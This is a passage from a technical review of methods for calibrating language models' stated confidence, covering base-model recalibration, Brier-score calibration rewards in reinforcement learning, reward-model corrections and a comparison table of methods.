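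*BaseCal* (2026) finds that base models are also better calibrated on free-form answers, and uses the base model to score the tuned model's answers. A version that needs less compute learns to convert the tuned model's internal representation into the base model's. *SupportCal* (2026) shows that putting back some of the questions on which the two models disagree can improve calibration, though the benefit shrinks when nearly all of them count in full. The tuned model is probably wrong more often on those questions, so leaving them all out hides some of its overconfidence.

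The strongest evidence against the approach comes from reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested five Qwen3 models on five datasets, and the base models' confidence did poorly compared with agreement among each tuned model's own samples.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* changes the reward in reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers, assesses its uncertainty and states a confidence $c$. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

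$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% confidence and 0.40 by stating 100%. In general, if an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a model that states confidence $p$ earns $p^2$ on average. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. It also matters that the Brier score is bounded. If log loss replaced it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

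*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also derives a practical interpretation of the reward. Suppose a system shows an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. It gains $1-t$ if the answer it shows is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. The system's score, averaged over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, is half the reward.

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some or all of the necessary evidence removed. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science:

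| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other data | AUROC, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

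Rescaling stated confidence couldn't have produced the improvement in AUROC. After training with right-or-wrong rewards, the model's stated confidence didn't indicate which answers were right, so the best correction would have been to replace every confidence value with the model's average accuracy.

However, the same model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA and an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the calibration reward achieved. Temperature scaling might have made them a strong alternative to the calibration reward on familiar questions, but the main comparison doesn't include it. On the other datasets, their AUROC was only 0.60.

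The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. When the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was prompted to write such an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. However, its ECE on unfamiliar data was high, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

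Later results are mixed. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the calibration reward lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.534 to 0.224 on the 2024 AIME and from 0.115 to 0.051 on an easier set of mathematics problems. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that several attempts to train Qwen3 14B with a similar reward didn't work. In the longest run, mean stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned. Supervised training from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031 on familiar questions.

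Wang and colleagues suggest that such training can stall because the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write. If it almost never writes "60%", the reward has few chances to reinforce that value. In another extension, *RL-ARC* (2026), the model also states its confidence in its reasoning.

### Correcting the reward model

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers rely on a reward model. Leng and colleagues tested two remedies for such models' bias towards confident wording. One is the corrected reward model described earlier. The other keeps the original reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, then adjusts the score:

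$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the response's score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. A response that scores 1 above that average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% and loses 0.6 if it stated 20%.

Neither remedy needs labels beyond the usual preference data, and both kept chat quality about the same. For Llama 3 8B answering directly, average ECE over six tests was 0.459 with the original reward model, 0.375 with the corrected reward model and 0.334 with the adjusted scores. Average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.56 with the corrected model and to 0.54 with the adjusted scores.

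The adjusted score is linear in $s$, so the model maximizes its expected score by stating 100% confidence in any response it expects to be better than average. The Brier reward avoids this flaw. The adjusted score also rewards responses for being better than average rather than for being correct.

### The methods side by side

The entries below show what each method requires and where researchers have tested it. They come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods by size of effect.

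| Method | Labels beyond ordinary training | Training cost | Access | Discrimination | Calibration under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Held-out answers | Almost none | Logits | Little or no change | Good under mild shift, weak under strong shift |
| Base-model recalibration | None | Almost none, plus running a base model | Logits | Little or no change | Usually refitted on the new task |
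| Answer-only fine-tuning | Answers (3,000 in the test) | A short fine-tuning run | Weights | Not reported | Better on ARC-Challenge |
| Calibration rewards | Checkable answers | A reinforcement learning run | Weights | Better | Better on six datasets, but ECE still 0.21 |
| Corrected reward models | None | A reinforcement learning run | Weights | Slightly better | Not tested separately |
| Label smoothing | None | Almost none during tuning | Weights | Worse in image classifiers, untested in chatbots | Mixed, best under strong shift |
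| Input-sensitivity penalties | None | About 1.2 times ordinary fine-tuning for JacHess | Weights | Not reported | Not tested on language models |
| Spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process | None | Small | Weights | Better at spotting out-of-scope requests | Better on images, mostly from the Gaussian process |
| Flat minima | None | At least 1.25 times ordinary training | Weights | Not reported | Gain disappeared on Llama 3 8B |
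| Weight noise | None | Small, but about ten passes per answer | Weights | Unclear | Depends on the method and subject |
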